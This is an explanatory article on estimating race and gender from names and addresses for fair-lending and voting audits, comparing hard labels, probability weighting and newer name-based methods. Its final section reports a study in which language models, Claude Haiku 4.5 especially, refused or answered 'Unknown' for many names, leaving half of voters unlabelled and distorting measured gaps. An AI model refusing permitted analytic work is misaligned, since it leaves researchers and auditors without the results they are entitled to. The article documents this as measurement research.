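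The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the new rule on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second suit against the rule. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep their own strict anti-discrimination rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. The new rule's three subjects do not include the general ban on asking about race, so a lender or state that wants to measure disparities in car loans still has to infer race and decide how to handle uncertain cases.

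### Hard labels and weights

Chen and colleagues compare two ways of using probabilities of group membership to measure a gap between groups. They write Z for the information the auditor uses to infer a person's group, such as surname and address, and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the loan is approved and 0 if it is refused.

The *threshold rule* assigns a person to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off q of at least one half, and drops anyone with no probability above q. The rule that the CFPB criticised instead counts everyone below the cut-off as a non-member.

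The *weighted estimator* keeps everyone and counts each person in every group, in proportion to the probability of belonging to it:

rate for group u = Σ P(Aᵢ = u | Zᵢ) × Yᵢ / Σ P(Aᵢ = u | Zᵢ)

Aᵢ is the actual group of person i. The formula printed in the paper mistakenly uses one group's probability in both groups' averages, which would make every measured gap zero.

In Chen and colleagues' first example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 advantaged and 30 disadvantaged applicants, and the poor one has 30 and 70. The true gap in approval rates is 40 points, but hard labels give 100. Weighting counts each applicant from the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of an advantaged person and 0.3 of a disadvantaged one, and does the reverse for the poor neighbourhood. This gives 70 approvals among 100 advantaged people and 30 among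 100 disadvantaged people, so the measured gap is the correct 40 points.

Chen and colleagues' other example has the same two neighbourhoods, but the lender favours disadvantaged applicants over their neighbours:

| Neighbourhood | Advantaged applicants approved | Disadvantaged applicants approved | All applicants approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 49 of 70 (70%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 73 of 100 |
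| Poor | 6 of 30 (20%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 27 of 100 |

Overall, the lender approves 55% of advantaged applicants and 45% of disadvantaged ones, so the true gap is 10 points. With hard labels, the measured gap is the difference between the two neighbourhoods' approval rates, 73% − 27%, or 46 points. With weighting, the advantaged group's estimated approval rate is 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 27%, or 59.2%, and the disadvantaged group's is 40.8%. That gap is 18.4 points, much closer than 46 but still nearly twice the true gap.

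Weighting can also do worse than hard labels. Suppose a lender ignores neighbourhood and approves 60% of advantaged and 40% of disadvantaged applicants everywhere, so the true gap is 20 points. The overall approval rate is then 54% in the rich neighbourhood and 46% in the poor one. Hard labels give a gap of 8 points, as the attenuation formula predicts, and weighting gives only 3.2.

### Why hard labels err in either direction

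A hard label can distort a group's rate in two ways. It brings in outsiders, and it leaves out members, who either get the wrong label or get none. Let e be the share of people labelled u who don't belong to u, and let m be the share of u's members who don't get that label. Then

error in u's rate = e × Δ₁ − m × Δ₂

Δ₁ is the outsiders' approval rate minus the correctly labelled members' rate, and Δ₂ is the left-out members' approval rate minus that same rate. Chen and colleagues' theorem has three coefficients, but the terms combine into these two differences.

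For the lender that favours disadvantaged applicants, e and m are both 0.3. Compared with advantaged people in the rich neighbourhood, the disadvantaged outsiders there do 10 points better, and the advantaged people left out, who live in the poor neighbourhood, do 50 points worse. The estimated advantaged rate is therefore 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 18 points too high. The disadvantaged rate is 18 points too low for the same reasons. Of the 36-point error in the gap, 30 points come from differences between neighbourhoods and 6 from differences within them.

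With the lender that ignores neighbourhood, people left out are approved at the same rate as other members of their group, so Δ₂ is zero. The outsiders labelled as advantaged have an approval rate 20 points below that of actual members, which lowers the measured advantaged rate by 6 points. The measured disadvantaged rate rises by 6 points, so the measured gap is 12 points too small. The sign of the error therefore depends on how approval varies between and within neighbourhoods, and an auditor without race data usually knows neither.

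A higher cut-off reduces the number of outsiders but leaves out more members, so Δ₂ matters more. Chen and colleagues simulated a city with three neighbourhoods of 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 people, in which 20%, 50% and 80% of residents are advantaged. A cut-off of 0.75 drops the whole middle neighbourhood. If the approval rates are 30%, 50% and 70%, with no difference between groups in the same neighbourhood, the true gap is 15.5 points. Dropping the middle neighbourhood would raise it to 23 points even if the auditor knew everyone else's race, because the two remaining neighbourhoods differ most in both racial make-up and approval rate. Wrong labels among the remaining people raise it to 40 points. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 changes nothing, since no one in the middle neighbourhood has a probability above one half.

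### What weighting loses

Weighting has only one source of error. It credits both groups in a neighbourhood with the neighbourhood's average result, so it keeps differences between neighbourhoods and erases differences within them. Where neighbours of different groups fare alike, nothing is lost. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a large sample,

error in u's rate = − E[Cov(1{A = u}, Y | Z)] / P(A = u)

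The expression 1{A = u} is 1 for members of u and 0 for everyone else. The covariance is positive if members of u do better than other people with the same Z, and E averages it over the population. If Z is surname and address, weighting errs only when race and outcome remain related among people who share both. (BIRDiE, a newer method, relies on a different condition, that surname and outcome are unrelated among people of the same race and place.)

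With two groups, the result becomes simpler if the advantaged group's lead over people with the same Z is the same everywhere. Call that lead d. Then

weighted gap = true gap − (1 − r²) × d

where r is the correlation between the probabilities and actual membership. It is 1 when the probabilities identify everyone's group and 0 when they carry no information. In the two-neighbourhood examples r² is 0.16, so weighting erases 84% of any difference between neighbours. For the lender that favours disadvantaged applicants, d is −10, and the measured gap is 10 + 8.4, or 18.4 points. When White applicants do better than their neighbours, d is positive and weighting makes the gap look too small.

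Analysts can also use the probabilities in a regression, by fitting a line to approval rates against the probability of being advantaged. The line's slope is the weighted gap divided by r², which gives very different answers:

| Lender | True gap | Hard labels | Weighting | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes only by neighbourhood | 40 | 100 | 40 | 250 |
| Favours disadvantaged neighbours | 10 | 46 | 18 | 115 |
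| Goes only by group | 20 | 8 | 3 | 20 |

The regression produces impossible gaps of more than 100 points because it attributes the whole difference between neighbourhoods to race. Real analyses add controls for income and credit history, which should reduce this error but may not remove it. Because weighting and regression can err in opposite directions, an analyst who reports using probabilities directly should also state which of the two they used.

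### A fair coin as a weight of one half

Counting an unlisted person as half a woman and half a man, which matches the fair coin on average, is weighting with a probability of one half. An auditor who knows nothing about the person would use this weight. If the list is accurate, listed names have a probability of 0 or 1, so the only covariance left is among unlisted people. In the worked audit's pool of 1,000 applicants, with equal numbers of women and men and 30% of names unlisted, r² is 0.7. The classifier selects women 10 points less often than men among unlisted people too, so the weighted gap is 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 7 points, the same attenuation that the coin produced.

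The threshold rule would drop the same people, because their probability of one half never exceeds a cut-off of one half or more. So for an unlisted name, choosing between assigning gender by coin flip and dropping the person is the same as choosing between weighting and a threshold when the auditor has no information. Dropping people with unlisted names preserves the full 10-point gap here because they fare like everyone else of their sex.

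Chen and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the probabilities are right. A weight of one half is wrong when only a fifth of the unlisted people are women. Assigning gender by coin flip made the same error, so the fraud filter appeared to have a gender gap even though it treated women and men alike. BISG's error is less severe, but its probabilities still overcounted Black mortgage applicants by 20%.

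Better information reduces the loss by raising r². In the CFPB's mortgage sample, the correlation between the estimated probability of being Black and applicants' own answers was 0.40 with surname alone, 0.58 with location alone and 0.70 with BISG, which uses both. If the probabilities were accurate, weighting by surname alone would erase 84% of any difference between Black applicants and others with the same surname. Weighting by location alone would erase 66% of any difference between those with the same location, and BISG would erase 51% between those who share both. Assigning everyone by coin toss would erase the whole difference.

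### Seventeen million mortgage applications

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The public records include each applicant's race, the lender's decision and the census tract, but no names, so the researchers used location alone. They gave every applicant in a tract the racial mix of its adult population in the 2010 census. For example, an applicant in one Alabama tract counted as 86% White, 10% Black, 2% Hispanic and 1% Asian or Pacific Islander. They then compared the approval-rate gaps from each method with the gaps computed from recorded race.

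Hard labels overstated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and a higher cut-off made the overstatement worse. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 also increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. The estimated approval rates for White applicants were about right, but those for Black and Hispanic applicants were too low because the threshold rule kept the people who lived where their own group predominated, and they had lower approval rates than those who lived elsewhere. White applicants' approval rates varied much less between these two kinds of area.

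The smaller error at 0.5 is not a reason to prefer that cut-off. White applicants also did better than their Black and Hispanic neighbours, so wrong labels made the gap look smaller and offset part of the overstatement. Chen and colleagues warn that the two errors may not offset each other in the same way in other data. Without recorded race, an auditor cannot find the cut-off at which they cancel.

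Weighting understated the same gaps. Most people lived in tracts where White applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, and weighting erased that difference. The true gap therefore lay between the two estimates in these data, but an auditor cannot count on that elsewhere. Both methods overstated the gap for the lender that favoured disadvantaged neighbours and understated it for the lender that went only by group.

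This did not test BISG, which also uses surnames and so separates groups better than location alone. Chen and colleagues argue that the same pattern between places explains most of the exaggeration that earlier researchers found when they used BISG with a cut-off. That is plausible, since BISG also relies on location, but it does not show that the CFPB overstated the disparity at Ally. In its 2014 paper, the agency describes using probabilities without a cut-off, and the direction of the error would depend on the calculation and the controls for risk.

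BISG can also understate disparities. In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) studied small-business loans and found that BISG made large errors for Black Americans. These errors reduced the measured racial gaps in approval rates by 43%, so a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 5.7. The reduction was greater for traditional lenders than for financial technology companies, so an auditor who applied the same correction to both could misjudge which had the larger gap.

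Weighting is easiest to defend when the direction of its error is known. If other evidence shows that White applicants do at least as well as otherwise similar neighbours of other races, the weighted gap probably understates the true gap. That evidence has to come from data with recorded race, such as mortgage records or a survey of the lender's own customers, and it may not apply to car loans.

An auditor checking a computer program can sometimes avoid the error altogether. If the program decides from income, debt and credit score, and the auditor estimates each person's race from those same inputs as well as from surname and address, people with identical information get identical decisions, so there is no difference between groups among them for weighting to erase. Chen and colleagues confirmed this with partly simulated mortgage data. The probabilities are hard to get, because census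 tables give race by surname and by place but not by credit score. The auditor therefore needs a separate set of similar applicants whose race and financial details are both on record.

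## Surname lists: giving an unlisted name a probability

BISG starts from the census surname table, which does not include the surnames of about one in ten Americans. The CFPB dropped applicants with unlisted surnames from its test. Most researchers keep such people and take their probabilities from another source. Their choice affects how many people they count in each group and the gap they measure between groups.

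The current table dates from April 2026 and lists 156,621 surnames, each with at least 100 bearers (U.S. Census Bureau, *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*, 2026). The same release includes first names, which the bureau had not published since 1990, with counts by sex and by race (U.S. Census Bureau, *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*, 2026). The first-name counts are also useful for gender audits because the census counts residents born abroad and the Social Security list does not.

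People with unlisted surnames are not a cross-section of the population. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, looked up two million voters in Florida and North Carolina, where people can state their race when they register. By their counts, about 30% of Hispanic voters had unlisted surnames, compared with 19% of Asian, 10% of White and 8% of Black voters. (The paper's introduction puts the Hispanic figure at 10% to 12%, which does not fit its own table.)

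Imai, Olivella and Rosenman (2022) found that only 4% of Hispanic voters in six Southern states had unlisted surnames, using the 2010 table, in *Addressing census data problems in race imputation via fully Bayesian Improved Surname*. They also used the census's list of Spanish surnames and removed punctuation before matching. Some of Dasanaike and Imai's examples are double surnames such as Reyes-Vidales, so part of the difference may come from how the researchers matched names.

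### One surname, five answers

The census table does not include Recenello, the surname of a North Carolina voter in Dasanaike and Imai's examples. Suppose someone with this name lives in a neighbourhood that is 50% Black, 40% White, 8% Hispanic and 2% Asian.

An auditor without the address could use the racial make-up of the whole country. Another option is the table's row for "all other names", which gives the combined make-up of everyone whose surname is too rare to list. An auditor with the address can combine either one with the neighbourhood's shares, using BISG in this form:

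P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | g) × P(r | s) / P(r)

Here P(r | g) is group r's share of the neighbourhood, P(r | s) its share of people with the surname, and P(r) its share of the country. If the national shares replace the unknown P(r | s), they cancel with P(r) and only the neighbourhood's shares remain. Standard software does this, so BISG uses only the address for an unlisted surname.

The fifth option is a model that predicts race from a name's spelling. The table below uses 2010 census shares from *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2022).

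| Source of the probabilities for Recenello | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National shares, no address | 66% | 12% | 17% | 5% |
| "All other names" row, no address | 69% | 9% | 14% | 8% |
| Address alone | 40% | 50% | 8% | 2% |
| "All other names" row and address | 48% | 41% | 8% | 4% |
| Spelling model and address | 98% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

An auditor who wanted a single label would choose "Black" from the address alone and "White" after adding the row for rare names, although that row contains nothing specific to Recenello. The voter had reported being White, so the spelling model's prediction was correct. But the example was hand-picked, and the model also used the voter's first and middle names.

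The spelling model first uses a language-processing program to turn each name into 1,024 numbers, called an embedding, so that names with similar spellings or origins get similar numbers. A neural network then learns how these numbers relate to race and applies the pattern to unlisted names. Dasanaike and Imai trained one version on the surnames in the census table and another on the full names of two million voters in four other Southern states.

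They tested the models on voters with unlisted surnames, comparing each group's predicted share of a census tract with its actual share. For Hispanic voters in North Carolina, the average error was 12.2 percentage points with the address alone, 9.6 with the surname model and 3.0 with the full-name model. In Florida the error fell less, from 8.1 points with the address alone to 7.3 with the surname model and 5.3 with the full-name model, probably because Florida has far more Hispanic voters than the states in the training data.

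Predicting race from address alone also produces errors that vary with income. The predictions were least accurate for White voters in the poorest tracts and for Black and Hispanic voters in the richest. A well-off Black applicant in a mostly White suburb, for example, is given a high probability of being White. This is a problem for lending audits because income affects who gets a loan. The pattern was much weaker with the spelling models.

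Many countries have no table of surnames by race or ethnicity. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) instead starts with short lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can generate. A surname's resemblance to a listed name does not by itself give the probability that a person belongs to that group. The paper's generated list of Asian surnames includes Lee, for example, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black.

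To get probabilities, Chasalow and colleagues sort similar names into clusters and look at where the people in each cluster live. Suppose that one area is 80% group X and 20% group Y, that another is the reverse, and that a cluster accounts for 5% of residents in the first area and 2% in the second. If x and y are the shares of each group with names in the cluster, then

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.05 and 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.02

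The solution is x = 6% and y = 1%, so in an evenly mixed area about 86% of the people with these names belong to group X. The calculation doesn't require knowing any individual's race, but it assumes that members of a group are equally likely to have these names wherever they live.

### Blocks where the census counted nobody

The address can also mislead. Imai and colleagues studied 38 million voters and found that just under a million lived in a census block where the 2010 census had counted no one of their own race. This was true of 20% of Asian voters, 5% of Hispanic voters, 4% of Black voters and 1% of White voters. Some had moved in since the census. The census also misses people, and the Census Bureau adds small errors to its counts to protect privacy.

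BISG multiplies the surname probability by the group's share of the block, so if the census counted nobody from a group in a block, anyone living there gets a zero probability of belonging to that group, whatever their surname. For example, 94% of people called Rodriguez in the 2010 table are Hispanic, but BISG would give a Rodriguez no chance of being Hispanic in a block where the census counted 40 White residents and nobody else.

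Imai and colleagues treat the census counts as error-prone measurements of the block's true make-up. For each voter, their method gives every group a weight:

weight for group r = P(s | r) × (census count + other voters now assigned to r + 1)

Both counts refer to the voter's own block. The program draws a race for each voter at random according to these weights and updates the counts. It repeats this for 1,500 rounds and discards the first 500. This is a form of random assignment, but the odds are informed and the result is averaged over many draws. Before any other voters are counted, the Rodriguez in the all-White block has about a 65% chance of being Hispanic.

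This correction does little for an unlisted surname because P(s | r) is then the same for every group. With five groups, a person with an unlisted surname in that block has a 1 in 45 chance, or about 2%, of being Hispanic. Imai and colleagues therefore added names from the voter files of the six states, leaving out whichever state they were testing. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) describes the published lists, which contain 338,000 surnames as well as first and middle names.

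| Share of voters given the wrong label | BISG with census surnames | With the error model | With added names too |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 16.7% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| White | 9.0% | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| Black | 27.5% | 20.9% | 17.8% |
| Hispanic | 19.4% | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| Asian | 49.9% | 39.9% | 30.3% |

Adding names improved labeling most for Asian voters, though the method still mislabels almost a third of them. It also made the probabilities for Hispanic and Asian voters slightly less well calibrated, which matters to anyone who uses probabilities instead of labels. If fewer than 70% of the people given a 70% chance of being Asian are Asian, a count weighted by those probabilities will be too high, even though more of the labels are correct.

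In a separate comparison, standard BISG with nothing added gave the wrong label to 65% of Hispanic voters with unlisted surnames and 18% of those with listed ones. The figures were 85% and 40% for Asian voters, 64% and 36% for Black voters, and 6.5% and 6.1% for White voters. The paper's two comparisons start from different error rates for Black voters, so figures from one should not be compared with figures from the other. The free software that Khanna, Bertelsen and Olivella describe in *Package 'wru'* now offers both the error model and the spelling model.

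### Right totals, wrong gaps

Kozlowski and colleagues studied 1.6 million US-affiliated first authors of scientific articles. They compared hard labels with *fractional counting*, their term for adding up probabilities as the CFPB did. They tried seven ways of using first names and surnames with a 90% cut-off, and all seven severely undercounted Black authors compared with fractional counting. Most also overcounted White authors, though using surnames alone did not. Black and White Americans share many surnames, so few names give at least a 90% probability that someone is Black, as Washington does at 91.6%.

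That study used fractional counting as its benchmark, so it cannot show whether fractional totals are accurate. Chasalow and colleagues tested them against the race Florida voters reported for themselves. Assigning each voter the most likely race overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities, as fractional counting does, understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

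Fractional counting still needs a probability for each unlisted surname. In Kozlowski and colleagues' data, 774,381 articles had a first author with such a name. (The paper calls this 18.75% of its dataset, but it is 14% of the 5.4 million articles reported elsewhere in the paper.) The choice of fallback makes a large difference to the number of these articles credited to Asian authors:

- With national shares, 5.0% are Asian, or about 39,000 articles.
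- With the "all other names" row, 8.2% are Asian, or about 63,000.
- With the average for authors whose surnames are listed, 24.5% are Asian, or about 190,000.

Kozlowski and colleagues recommend the last of these, preferably calculated within the author's discipline. They warn that it probably still undercounts Asian authors. Recent immigrants are more likely to have unlisted surnames, and most Asian recipients of American doctorates hold temporary visas, compared with 11% of White recipients. Filling in the average also gives the same overall shares as dropping authors with unlisted surnames.

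Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, measured the error from hard labels in a commercial voter file that campaigns and academics use widely. In North Carolina, the file labelled 28.2% fewer people as Black than had identified themselves as Black, a shortfall of more than 400,000 voters. Probabilities that were too low caused 16.3 percentage points of this, and turning them into labels caused the other 11.9. Dong and colleagues prove that the error from labelling can grow as the probabilities become less informative. With no information, everyone gets the majority's label, and an unlisted surname without an address gives almost no information.

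Drawing each label at random according to the person's probabilities removes the part of the error that labelling causes. But it was right for only 77.6% of individuals, compared with 84.4% for most-likely labels. Dong and colleagues' own method chooses all the labels together so that the totals match the probabilities, and it was right for 84.1%. It cannot distinguish between people who have the same probabilities. If 100 people each have a 10% chance of being Black, the method has to label 10 of them Black without any data to show which 10.

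Researchers still use hard labels. *Trends in medical debt in the United States by imputed borrower race* gives each borrower the most likely label and breaks ties at random. Random tie-breaking decided the labels of only 2,752 people, or 0.01% of the sample.

Fractional counting can give the right number of Black and White people and still misstate the gap in outcomes between them, because it erases differences in outcome between those who share a surname and an address, as weighting did in the mortgage data. Among people with unlisted surnames, probabilities can reduce this error only if they differ between people who share an address. A spelling model provides such differences, but a national average gives every unlisted surname the same probabilities.

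### When the reference population has a different mix

A probability from a reference list describes the population the list was drawn from, which may have a different demographic mix from the group being audited. For example, suppose 100 people in a field that is 10% women have first names that are equally common among men and women in the reference population. Assigning their genders by a fair coin flip would label about 50 of them as women, when only about 10 are.

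Antonoyiannakis, Chaté and colleagues (2023), in *Global method for gender profile estimation from distribution of first names*, give a correction. If p is the share of women among people with a name in a reference population that is half women, and η is the number of women per man in the field, the share in the field is

ηp / (ηp + 1 − p)

In a field where 10% of people are women, η is 1/9. A name that is 99% female on the list then belongs to a woman 92% of the time. The figure falls to 50% for a name that is 90% female on the list, and to 10% for a name that is 50% female.

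The difficulty is that η is what the auditor wants to find out. Antonoyiannakis and colleagues' global gender estimation method, gGEM, infers it from all the names at once. The invented field below has 1,000 people, 100 of them women:

| Names | Share of women on the list | People in the field | Women according to the list | Actual women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly women's | 90% | 144 | 130 | 72 |
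| Mostly men's | 10% | 656 | 66 | 8 |
| Evenly shared | 50% | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| All | | 1,000 | 295 | 100 |

Adding up the list's probabilities gives 29.5% women, almost three times the true share. gGEM looks for a share of women that stays the same when the auditor assumes it, corrects every probability to match, and adds up the results. Assuming 20% gives 15.7%, and assuming 5% gives 6.0%. Between 0% and 100%, only an assumption of 10% gives the same figure back.

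In mathematical form, let δ(s) be the share of women minus the share of men among people with name s on the list, N(s) the number of people in the field with that name, and γ the share of women minus the share of men in the field. gGEM finds the γ for which

Σ N(s) × δ(s) / (1 + γ × δ(s)) = 0

In this example γ is −0.8, which means 10% women and 90% men. A name with a probability of one half has a δ of zero and adds nothing to the sum. Giving unlisted names that probability is therefore harmless in gGEM, but equivalent to leaving them out.

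Antonoyiannakis and colleagues tested gGEM on artificial groups. In a group of 100,000 people with Brazilian names, 4% of them women, adding up the list's probabilities gave an estimate of 5.7% women, while gGEM gave 4.1%. gGEM was less accurate when the list and the names came from different countries. When a Brazilian list was used for American names, it contained the names of 76% of the men but only 70% of the women, and all the methods had errors of up to about 5 percentage points. A combined American, Brazilian and French list reduced gGEM's error to less than half a point. The tests suggest that the estimates become unreliable when the list covers less than about 75% of people.

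The method assumes that, among people of the same gender, a person's name is unrelated to their chance of entering the field. A field that recruits heavily from abroad violates this assumption, because its members' names differ from those on the list for reasons unrelated to gender. gGEM also estimates only the make-up of a group. Its corrected probabilities would remove the false gap that assigning gender by a fair coin created in the fraud-filter example, but two people with the same name would still get the same probability, so some attenuation would remain.

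### Surnames that come from a husband

A listed surname can mislead more than an unlisted one. Most married American women take their husband's surname, so an Asian woman who marries a White man may have a surname that the census table lists as almost entirely White. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, measured the effect among more than 38 million voters in the six Southern states, using BISG with first names added. The method correctly labeled 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. It was slightly more accurate for Black women than for Black men.

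North Carolina's old voter files show the surnames women had before they changed them, which makes it possible to test whether marriage is the reason. Dasanaike looked at women who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one. The method labelled 10.9% of the Hispanic women correctly from their current surname and 50.6% from their earlier one. For the Asian women, the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%. The earlier surname did not improve accuracy for women whose partner was of the same race.

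These mistakes bias the estimate because the women affected differ from others of their race. Among Asian women registered with one of the two main parties, 35.4% of those with a White partner were Democrats, compared with 51.9% of those with an Asian partner. Women with White partners were also more likely to vote. Dasanaike cannot say whether marriage changes women's politics or women with different politics marry different kinds of partners, but either would bias the estimate.

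For a weighted estimate, the bias is approximately

m(1 − m)(a₁ − a₂) / (m × a₂ + (1 − m) × a₁) × d

Here m is the share of the group's women who have the surname of a husband of another race. The method gives these women an average probability a₂ of belonging to their own group, and it gives the group's other women an average probability a₁. The other women's average outcome minus these women's is d. If m is 13%, a₁ is 0.60, a₂ is 0.15 and d is 16 points, the bias is 1.5 points. Dasanaike calculates a bias of 1.6 points for the Democratic share of Asian women.

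BIRDiE does not solve the problem, because a surname that reveals a husband's race can be related to the outcome even among women of the same race and place. Dasanaike tried replacing married surnames with maiden names wherever a woman's middle name seemed to preserve one, and otherwise ignoring the surname of any woman who shared it with her partner:

| Gap between Asian women and Asian men | Self-reported race | BIRDiE with current surnames | BIRDiE with married surnames replaced or ignored |
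|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic registration | 5.2 points | 9.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Voting in 2024 | 4.0 points | 2.3 points | 4.4 points |

Ignoring a surname means treating it as unlisted and relying on the first name and address. For Asian women, this made the measured gap more accurate than using the surname did. But it raised the error in the turnout gap between Black women and men from 0.3 points to 1.0, because surnames are better evidence of Black women's race than of their husbands' politics.

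An audit that measures race and gender together, such as one comparing Asian women's loan approvals with Asian men's, could therefore find a gap that comes partly from who married whom. Its direction depends on how intermarried women fare, which the auditor's file does not show. Dasanaike advises researchers to report how much their results change when they replace or leave out married surnames. This check matters most where a group is small. The predicted bias in the Democratic share of Asian women is 3.0 to 4.1 points in states such as Montana and Maine, but 0.9 in California.

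In Lebanon, a married woman's registered address can mislead, because she keeps her family surname but the state moves her registration to her husband's home district. For women registered under a religious sect other than their own, a method that combined name and place identified their own sect 29.4% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the name alone. Ignoring place for all women would do more harm than good, because it would cut accuracy from 88.6% to 68.8% for the much larger number registered under their own sect.

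## Language models that decline to label a name

A large language model can label a name without a reference list because its training text contained many names, along with clues about the people who had them. Auditors can often get a label for a surname that the census never tabulated. When the model gives no label, the person is left out, as they would be if a reference list lacked their name, and the people left out may again differ from those who are labelled.

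In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) measured how much these missing labels matter. They gave the same names to seven conventional tools and three language models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that anyone can download and run on a laptop. All three models came out in 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

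### Three ways to get no label

The researchers asked each model for a single category and offered "Unknown" as one of the choices. A model could leave a name unlabelled by refusing, which meant an empty reply or a statement that it would not classify people by race. It could answer "Unknown". It could also give a category that the study had no use for, mainly "Middle Eastern", because the voters in the test had described themselves as White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or other. For 19,998 voters in North Carolina, the answers divided as follows:

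| Model | Usable label | Refusal | "Unknown" | Unusable category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.0% | 20.9% | 29.0% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.8% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

An auditor can recode "Middle Eastern" as White, as the US census does, and may be able to avoid refusals by rewording the request. "Unknown" is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that a name is common in several groups or that the model has little information about it. Language models have been poor at recognising ambiguity. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (2024) gave earlier models a "neutral" option and found that most identified over 80% of men's and women's names but under 40% of gender-neutral ones.

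Pipal and colleagues use two measures of accuracy. *Conditional accuracy* is the share of labelled people whose label is right. *Total accuracy* is the share of all people who get the right label, so

total accuracy = coverage × conditional accuracy

A tool that labels only easy names can have high conditional accuracy and low total accuracy. Published comparisons usually report the conditional figure.

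### Ten thousand Chinese names

For gender, the researchers used 10,000 Chinese first names in Latin letters, taken from records of about 30 million company shareholders that show how many women and men have each name. They drew 2,500 names from each of four bands, ranging from names held mostly by women to names held mostly by men. Ambiguous names are therefore far more common in the sample than among Chinese people, so the results do not show how well a tool would do on a typical Chinese workforce.

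| Tool | Names labelled | Labels matching the name's majority gender | Matching labels as a share of all names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genderize.io | 79.3% | 70.4% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 87.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | 85.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6% | 81.7% | 6.2% |

Much of the language models' lead came from labelling easier names. On the 735 names that both Haiku and Genderize.io labelled, each matched the majority 85.4% of the time. On the 2,308 names that both Gemini and Genderize.io labelled, Gemini's lead shrank from 17 points to 7 (87.7% against 80.9%). Gemini also labelled about a quarter of the 2,069 names that Genderize.io could not, and again matched the majority for 87.7% of them.

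Matching a name's majority gender is easier than getting an individual's gender right. If 60% of the people with a name are women, the label "woman" is still wrong for the other 40%. For a person picked at random from those with a labelled name, Haiku and Gemini would be right about 79% of the time and Genderize.io 65%.

If an auditor assigned gender by a fair coin to everyone a tool left unlabeled, about 62% of people would have the right label with Genderize.io, 58% with Gemini and 52% with Haiku. If the errors fell equally on women and men and were unrelated to the outcome, the measured gap would be about 23%, 16% and 5% of the true gap. Genderize.io has the lowest conditional accuracy but would preserve the most of the gap, because it leaves the fewest people to the coin.

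Coverage also depends heavily on whose names the auditor submits. In a third test, Haiku gave a gender for 95.7% of 300 authors cited in political science journals. Every tool agreed with a human coder on at least 97% of the authors that both the tool and the coder had labelled.

### The voters Haiku left out

The North Carolina sample contains 5,000 White, 5,000 Black, 5,000 Hispanic and 2,998 Asian voters by their own description, plus 2,000 others. Accuracy is scored on the four named groups:

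| Tool | Coverage | Conditional accuracy | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyethnicity | 100.0% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| BISG with census tract | 99.6% | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 45.1% |

On the 9,088 voters whom Haiku labelled, Haiku was right 89.3% of the time and pyethnicity, a neural network trained on voter files, was right 90.0% of the time. Pyethnicity's overall accuracy of 78.5% also counts the voters whom Haiku declined to label. Any tool that reports a confidence level can improve its score by labelling fewer people. When the researchers kept only the half of voters for whom pyethnicity was most confident, its conditional accuracy rose to 94.1%.

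Haiku left 75% of Black voters and 68% of White voters unlabelled, compared with 29% of Asian and 18% of Hispanic voters. When it labelled someone Black, it was right 95.8% of the time, but it correctly labelled only 16.8% of all Black voters, about the same as software that uses the surname alone. Black voters made up 25% of the sample, but only 9.7% of the labels Haiku gave were "Black".

### One gap too small, the other too large

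To see how the labels affect a measured gap, Pipal and colleagues linked the voters to their party registration and age. In the sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats. White voters were 54.4 years old on average and Black voters 50.1, a true gap of 4.3 years.

An audit based on Haiku's labels can go wrong because it drops people (selection) or because it puts people in the wrong group (misclassification). The voters' own answers make it possible to separate the two. The middle row below covers only the voters whom Haiku labelled, but sorts them by their self-reported race:

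| Voters and labels used | Gap in Democratic registration | Gap in age |
|---|---|---|
| All voters, self-reported race | 52.9 points | 4.3 years |
| Voters Haiku labelled, self-reported race | 48.7 points | 8.7 years |
| Voters Haiku labelled, Haiku's labels | 33.8 points | 10.3 years |

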